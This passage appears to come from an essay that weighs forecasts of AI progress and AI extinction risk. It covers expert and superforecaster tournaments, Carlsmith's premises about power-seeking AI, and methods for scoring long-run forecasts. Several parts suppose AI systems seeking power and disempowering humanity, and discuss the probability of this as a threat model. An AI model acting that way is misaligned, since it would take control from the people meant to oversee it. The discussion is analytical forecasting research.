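| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

According to the survey's abstract, 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results section shows that these respondents knew it at least fairly well.

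People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that others overstate catastrophic risks from AI. In the conclusion, Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that this is always possible, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group had only about 25 people, so 15% is about four of them.

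The few safety researchers in the sample could account for most of the correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Suppose the safety researchers also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, and ratings across the whole sample had a standard deviation of 1.3. Their presence would then produce a correlation of almost −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion.

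Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That is plausible, because people can't be persuaded by arguments they haven't heard. But causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it than people who think the danger is science fiction. Knowing a subject's terms can go along with believing its claims whether or not the claims are true. People who know epidemiologists' terms are probably more worried about pandemics than other people are, and with good reason, but people who can define transubstantiation are also more likely to be Catholic, which isn't evidence that the doctrine is true.

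The survey included an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused it. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and they read for a few minutes at most. A course lasting several weeks might have a larger effect. Researchers could test this by offering it to a random half of a group of volunteers and comparing the two halves a year later.

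Some people study the arguments closely and reject them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that its leading defences, including mathematical theorems, don't establish that version. One philosopher can't overturn a correlation, but his example shows that someone can know the literature without being concerned. Conversely, about half of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence by name. The survey measured knowledge of a community's vocabulary, and people can understand the ideas without knowing the terms.

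Safety researchers therefore deserve more weight on whether training will work as intended than on the overall probability of extinction. Their experiments on existing systems can prove them wrong about training, but their estimates of extinction risk also depend on politics and biology. Field found that safety researchers were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than other respondents, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. This is only a minor reason to doubt them, because those difficult concepts play little part in today's language models.

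### What do company staff, threat specialists and superforecasters add?

Staff at AI companies may know about models the public hasn't seen, and company leaders know how much they plan to spend and which safety measures they might drop under pressure. This knowledge helps them forecast how capabilities will grow and how their own companies will behave, but outsiders can't check it. Leaders also make public forecasts to attract investors, recruit staff and influence regulation, so an anonymous forecast from an engineer may be more informative than a chief executive's speech.

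Specialists in biology, security or politics can point out obstacles that AI researchers overlook, such as the practical difficulty of producing a pathogen. But they may also assume that attackers will have the same limitations as in the past. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Participants observed that risk modellers need people who know both a particular threat and how AI is developing, but that such people are even rarer than other specialists. To estimate how much an AI system would help with one step of a cyberattack, for example, someone has to know how attackers carry out that step and what the system can do.

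The participants gave their impression of this shortage rather than a count, and it may ease as more specialists use AI in their work. Until then, organisers could ask a biologist and an AI researcher to make an estimate together. Some researchers have asked language models to play the part of the missing experts. This is much cheaper, but the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure.

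Superforecasters have practice judging unfamiliar evidence and using it to estimate probabilities. Their record is most relevant to how governments will respond to AI, because they proved their skill on similar political questions. The workshop's participants thought superforecasters might partly substitute for specialists but doubted whether they could do so on highly technical questions. Karger also warned that there is very little research on whether anyone can forecast very unlikely events. People might be unable to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, in which case the estimates from both of the XPT's groups could be far too high.

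### Money, reputation and loyalty

All of these groups have something to gain from their opinions. AI companies profit from public confidence, and safety researchers depend on worried funders. Biosecurity specialists may lose funding if biological threats turn out to be small. Superforecasters have a reputation for resisting hype, and one who predicted imminent catastrophe might lose the respect of the others.

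Loyalty to a group can have the same effect as money. Field found that respondents' opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. Some clustering is logical, since people who think AI will have no goals of its own should also expect to be able to turn it off. But people may also adopt the opinions of those they work with and admire.

Opinions can determine which group a person belongs to. A superforecaster who becomes very worried about AI may take a job in AI safety, which raises the average level of worry among safety researchers and lowers it among the remaining superforecasters, without anyone learning anything. Selection also affects who answers surveys. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join the XPT because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may have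 stayed away too, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. If so, the tournament understated the gap between the two groups.

Bias makes a person's opinion less informative. If a neutral expert is four times as likely to warn of a danger when it is real as when it is not, their warning multiplies the odds of danger by four. An expert whose job depends on the danger might warn 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so their warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

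That calculation applies only to opinions that others have to take on trust. An argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it, but biased experts may leave out the arguments on the other side. Anyone who relies on safety researchers for the case that AI is dangerous should therefore also read a critic such as Thorstad, and anyone who relies on an AI company for reassurance should also read the safety researchers.

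### Did the XPT's participants know enough about AI?

Some participants complained after the XPT that few of the experts they met knew much about machine learning, and that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. Others thought the people worried about AI understood it only superficially. The tournament also covered dozens of questions, leaving little time for each. A participant commenting on *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* denied that most superforecasters had studied the arguments in depth and recalled barely any debate in their part of the tournament.

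Defenders of the superforecasters replied that the superforecasters had access to the experts' arguments and estimates and were not convinced, so their low forecasts reflected a judgement of the evidence rather than ignorance. The superforecasters may also have known more than AI researchers about how governments deal with threats.

Both accounts are probably true of some participants. Karger, who followed the discussions, thought some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. The objection was reasonable, but the superforecaster learned nothing from the exchange about why AI might be dangerous.

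The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project to see whether more discussion would help. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. This time, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, easily passing Critch's test, and Karger thought they largely understood one another's arguments by the end. Yet the two groups' views converged very little, with the worried group putting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%.

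If ignorance had been the main cause of the disagreement, the gap should have narrowed more. But the organisers had chosen the sceptics for their very low forecasts in the XPT, so other superforecasters might have been easier to persuade. The two groups also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas, and the worried group gave 88%.

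### Combining different experts' answers

If each group knows about a different part of the problem, an organiser could take each part's probability from the group that knows most about it and multiply the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the risk into six premises that would suit this method and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities.

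| Premise (by 2070, if the earlier ones are true) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than with it | 40% | 58% |
| Some of it seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
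| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which are mostly about technology and the incentives to use it. They were much more optimistic that people would prevent the worst outcomes. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for most of this exercise, so the funder's interests can't easily explain why the superforecasters' estimate was so much lower than his.

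If an organiser treats Carlsmith as the specialist on AI and combines the first three probabilities from the report with the last three from the superforecasters, the result is 0.1%. The reverse combination gives 10%. Both fall outside the range from the superforecasters' 0.2% to Carlsmith's 5%, so the choice of expert for each part affects the estimate more than the choice between the two complete forecasts.

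The last premise is partly a question of values, as Carlsmith points out, so forecasting skill may not help in judging it. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with Carlsmith's 95% raises their result from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing any prediction about what AI will do.

Small errors also compound. If all six estimates are a fifth too low, the product is only about a quarter of what it should be. People may hesitate to give any premise more than 90%, and six premises at 90% multiply to just 53%. Carlsmith also regards the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. Carlsmith has since raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

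Multiplying the premises' probabilities is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, which people find hard to imagine. When the superforecasters estimated the probability of all six premises being true, they gave 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

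Using different experts for different parts makes this problem worse. The superforecasters' 5% for permanent disempowerment depends on the kind of AI they imagined when they assumed the earlier premises were true. If Carlsmith had a more capable system in mind, multiplying Carlsmith's probability that such a system will be built by the superforecasters' probability of a takeover combines forecasts about two different systems.

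## Which groups have been most accurate about AI so far?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will disempower humanity, but many forecasts about how fast AI would improve can now be checked. The XPT's participants answered 172 questions between June and October 2022, and 38 of those had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

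### How close were the XPT's groups?

The most accurate group in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters scored almost exactly the same as experts answering questions in their own field. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

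Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's political experts had also done slightly worse than extrapolation.

Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right group would have. Taking the participants' median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. If scores follow a normal distribution, that improvement would move an average participant to the 84th percentile. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

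### Four surprises about AI

Experts and superforecasters differed more on AI than on the 38 questions as a whole. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
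| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised each time. If the experts' and superforecasters' views of AI progress were considered equally likely to be right at the start, each result would multiply the odds in favour of the experts' view by its ratio. If the four results are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65, and the experts should get more than 98% of the weight on questions like these.

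The results aren't independent, though, because a general improvement in language models raises scores on all three tests. If the four results count as one observation, the right figure is their geometric mean, about 2.8 to 1, which gives the experts 74% of the weight. If they count as two independent observations, the odds are 8 to 1 and the weight is 89%. The Olympiad requires full proofs rather than short answers, so it may be partly independent evidence. Odds between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1 are much easier to defend than 65 to 1.

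Even that may be generous to the experts, because the resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress, and four surprises in the same direction are not a random sample of them. A surprise also shifts the comparison more than an uneventful year does. For example, one XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

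The experts could lead on AI and still roughly tie with the superforecasters overall, partly because Brier scores differ little between two forecasts that are both badly wrong. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

### Knowledge of AI, or optimism about technology?

The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, and in that field their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

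So the experts expected faster progress in all six cases, and were closer to the truth in the four where progress was fast. General optimism about technology would produce this pattern even if the experts had no special knowledge of AI. The tournament had separate specialists in climate and AI, so the same group of optimists may not be responsible for both results. But specialists may tend to expect too much progress in the field they chose.

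Forecasters who understand AI should be able to tell which advances will happen and which won't. The four AI results can't test this, because AI did better than expected in all four.

LEAP also asked about forecasting itself, where the superforecasters are the specialists. The question was when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with ones superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, although in the XPT they had expected slower AI progress than any other group.

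It may still have been too slow. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses a human baseline that has not been updated since 2024. But results from live contests are similar. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points.

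This is some evidence that being close to a subject helps people anticipate progress in it. Optimism about one's own field could also explain the result, though that would be odd, since the superforecasters were predicting that machines would overtake them.

### People who expected rapid progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of the year. The 421 respondents mostly came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most forecasters do. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

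| Question | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
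| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the forecasters had a realistic sense of their own uncertainty. Participants could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. That is much better calibration than most experts achieve, though some of it may be luck because there were only five outcomes.

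The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this was certainly lucky. While the survey was running, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already higher than the median forecast for a year later among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards guessed somewhat too high, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

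People who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than people who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accurate benchmark forecasts can't show who is right about when AI will replace human workers, because a person can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about that date.

Combining knowledge of AI with practice at forecasting seems to have worked well. Ajeya Cotra, who studies both AI and how to forecast it, came third out of the 421. But understanding what drives progress isn't enough to get the date right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra correctly predicted in an influential 2020 forecast that companies would improve AI mainly by using more computing power, though the forecast's date for AGI now looks about twenty years too late.

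Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, which means a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Like the AI Digest participants, they had overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. They predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model at that point scored 74.5%.

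### Almost nobody expected the mathematics of 2026

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. One question asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, as Benjamin Todd, a member of LEAP's panel, points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

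OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations for fluid motion, on 8 September 2026 (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The researchers had expected such a solution to take 29 years, but it took 21 months. In October the company released solutions to more than 700 other open problems (*Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, 2026).

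The researchers' median of 2054 still implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, if they thought one was equally likely in any year, provided that it had not already come. LEAP's experts answered a similar question between August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). They had seen several more months of progress, and their question was easier, because AI only had to help substantially with the solution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their median as 60% by 2040, and AIgazine gives it as 20% by 2030. On the same assumption, 20% by 2030 implies only about a 4% chance in the year after the survey.

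Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave the problem a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, which he did in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

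Forecasters also underestimated progress on problems whose answers were already known. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the best score was 94%.

Mathematicians had trouble telling which open problems AI would solve. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes meetings in five cities in May 2026, where 500 mathematicians and physicists proposed open problems and graded their importance in advance. Three months later, AI had solved or helped to solve 10 of the 49 problems they accepted: 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 that would be solid results, 1 of the 6 major advances and 1 of the 3 breakthroughs. These results give little sign that AI was least likely to solve the most important problems,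 though the numbers are small and importance is not the same as difficulty.

AI researchers have also repeatedly moved their forecasts for human-level AI earlier. The median year in which they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If each forecast had made full use of the available evidence, later revisions should have been about as likely to push the date back as to bring it forward. Three revisions can't prove a bias, but they suggest that researchers were slow to recognise how fast their field was moving. Their median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment also rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

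The survey probably under-represents the researchers with the best information, because the top AI companies have been publishing less and less at the venues it draws on, as Portfolio notes.

### Were company leaders right?

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

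This ranking is less rigorous than the XPT's scores. Survey participants all answer the same questions, but company leaders choose what to predict, so their record depends on which of their statements someone picks. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the most prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it had marked one of five settled forecasts as correct. That forecast was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four failures included predictions by the heads of three AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

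The two assessments differ partly because one checks whether a forecast came true on time and the other measures how far off it was. A leader who predicted something for 2025 was wrong if it happens in 2026, but was far closer than a researcher who predicted 2054. The size of the error matters more to someone deciding when to prepare than whether the forecast was right to the month. But the leaders would have had the same commercial reasons to promise rapid progress if progress had stalled, so their recent success is weaker evidence of good judgement than the same forecasts would be from someone with nothing to gain.

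Todd's explanation for underestimating AI progress may apply to other cautious forecasters. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also hadn't appreciated that, when a benchmark score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Superforecasters have learned from political questions that things usually change less than people expect. Expecting little change made their forecasts too low for quantities that kept doubling.

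They seem to have adjusted since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same LEAP participants in summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both the experts and the superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. The superforecasters also gave earlier dates than the experts for some milestones. For example, they expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

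Even so, all three groups underestimated progress over the following months. In the same survey, the median forecasts for the longest task AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed in May, the research organisation METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The groups' medians differed by at most half an hour, so weighting them differently would have barely changed the combined forecast.

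### Capabilities and social effects

People who expected rapid progress have a less consistent record on how AI would affect the world. The AI Digest participants expected about 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, roughly three times the actual share. But they underestimated the AI companies' revenue by almost half, and only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true figure. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

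Revenue has continued to exceed most forecasts. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Cautious forecasters have been right so far about the economy as a whole. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Forecasters also had mixed results on dangerous uses of AI. Participants in the AI Digest survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks during 2025. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both went up. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many had argued, probably correctly, that AI would struggle to invent new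 kinds of threat, but they underestimated the chance that it would give people with basic training meaningful help with known ones, which could also raise the rating.

Politics and culture have been harder to predict. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year forecast up to 2026. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that most of its technical predictions held up, including AI agents and chatbots that write notes to themselves while they reason. Most of its political and cultural predictions did not, including a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems. *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. It predicted that China would bring its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but several of those companies were still competing independently at that point.

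This evidence comes mainly from one forecaster, so it can't show that everyone who is good at predicting capabilities is bad at predicting politics. But a plausible reason for the difference is that computing power and benchmark scores had followed fairly steady trends for years, and people who took those trends seriously did well. Nardo points out that no such trend can show whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or how the public will react to a serious accident. Those questions look more like the ones superforecasters built their reputation on, but neither the XPT's scores nor Todd's comparison tests whether superforecasters answer them better than AI experts do.

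## How can forecasters be judged when the outcome is decades away?

In the XPT, participants with accurate short-run forecasts disagreed about the risk of extinction, so their accuracy does little to settle the argument about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the accurate participants would therefore leave the combined estimate of extinction risk roughly unchanged.

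Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions, because the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship between skill and estimates of extinction risk. With 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also has a large effect on scores from only 38 questions. If these scores correlate at 0.5 with true skill, and skill correlates at −0.3 with the risk estimates, then the scores and estimates would correlate at only −0.15. A tournament of this size would miss that about half the time. Differences in skill were also small, since nearly all the participants forecast better than a typical member of the public.

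A clear correlation wouldn't have settled the matter either. Even if the most accurate participants had all put the risk near zero, we would still need evidence that skill at forecasting hydrogen prices two years ahead carries over to forecasts about the end of the century. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, and they will show whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. Very few forecasts are old enough to test a longer gap. Tetlock's 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders are, but those subjects change much more slowly than AI.

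Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge forecasters without waiting for the outcome.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting people with strong records and dividing them into two separate teams. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, the best way to match its median is to work out the true answer.

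The method can also reward laziness. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie are estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could do serious research and all say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the research whatever happens, however, they can win only by doing it too. For this reason, Karger and colleagues rely on forecasters who value their reputation for rigour.

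Private knowledge causes a different problem, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language does best to ignore it unless the other team is likely to have found it too. This problem is smaller when teams are large and share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

In a June 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes awarded at random. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. When the researchers scored participants'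 whole ranges, the first group did slightly better than the second.

So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring. But the experiment used questions on which the panel was likely to be roughly right, and Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased, so that individual errors cancel out. Nobody can check whether that assumption holds for forecasts of extinction. If the true risk is 3% and a shared blind spot leads both teams to estimate 0.3%, the person who says 0.3% wins the prize, and anyone who notices the mistake has a reason to keep quiet.

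The XPT asked participants for their own forecasts and for predictions of what other experts and superforecasters would say, which reduced the incentive to hide their opinions. In both groups, those who predicted others' answers best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar gives the medians for the best fifth of each group.

| AI risk by 2100 | Everyone in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
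|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

Someone who trusted this measure would conclude that the risk of extinction is well below 1%, and that the two groups disagree by a factor of about three instead of eight. But the top-scoring fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, whom many of them knew. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

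People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which gives those with common opinions an advantage in predicting other people's forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. They would have lost points for this even if they were right about AI. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also make more accurate short-run forecasts, but short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with views on extinction.

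### When a forecast of opinion looks like a probability

LEAP also used people's opinions in place of an outcome, because no official statistic will show whether AI progress up to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. Experts forecast what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and their forecasts averaged 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that figure as the probability of the scenario.

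That answer could come from an expert who is certain that most of the panel will choose a slower scenario, or from one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

A reader who spotted the error had also objected that the scenario only needed to be the best match of the three, so someone might choose it in 2030 even if much of the description hadn't come true. According to the reader's comment on the blogger titotal's post about the error, the institute quickly accepted this objection. It took longer to correct the error.

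### Scoring consistency

A doctor who reads the same file twice and calls the patient high-risk on Monday and low-risk on Friday must have been wrong at least once, and we can tell this without knowing what happened to the patient. Shanteau and David Weiss used this idea to score experts in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides the variation in a person's answers to different cases by the variation in their answers when the same case is repeated.

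In this invented example, three judges rate the danger of three cases from 0 to 100, and see each case twice.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest case | 20, 30 | 20, 50 | 60, 70 |
| Middle case | 40, 50 | 60, 30 | 40, 50 |
| Most dangerous case | 60, 70 | 40, 70 | 20, 30 |
| Index | 16 | 0.44 | 16 |

Judge A's average ratings for the three cases are 25, 45 and 65. Their variance, a standard measure of spread, is 400. Multiplying this by the number of viewings, two, gives 800. The two ratings of each case have a variance of 50, so the index is 800 ÷ 50 = 16. Judge B's ratings differ more between viewings than between cases, which gives an index below 1. Someone who answers at random will usually score around 1 if there are enough cases.

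Judge C scores as well as judge A but has the danger exactly backwards. Consistency is necessary for good judgement, but it can't show that someone is right.

Evidence on whether the index picks out experts is mixed. The index distinguished experts from non-experts in the two studies that Weiss and Shanteau used to demonstrate it. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins found no significant difference in scores between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the danger of flying in various weather conditions (*Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*). Geography students may know a lot about the weather, which could partly explain this result. It is harder to explain why people with more flying experience didn't score higher either.

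The index also needs a set of cases that judges can see more than once. Robinson and colleagues point out that it has no theory of which real cases are similar enough to compare. AI extinction is a single case, and asking about it twice would mostly test whether people remember their first answer. An organiser could instead describe thirty possible futures that differ in how fast AI improves, who controls it and how governments respond, then repeat some of them a month later. Someone who gave the same future a 2% risk the first time and 15% the second would deserve less weight. But a hedgehog with one simple theory of AI would probably do very well, so the test is better for ruling people out than for choosing among those who remain.

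### What months of argument achieved

If one side had much better arguments, a long debate should change some minds on the other side. In the XPT, participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for explanations that helped others forecast more accurately. Yet after four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if participants looked for support for what they already believed, and took less care when they were less likely to be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, as this explanation predicts. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would show the same pattern.

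In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together the 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics whose disagreement Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. The institute reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

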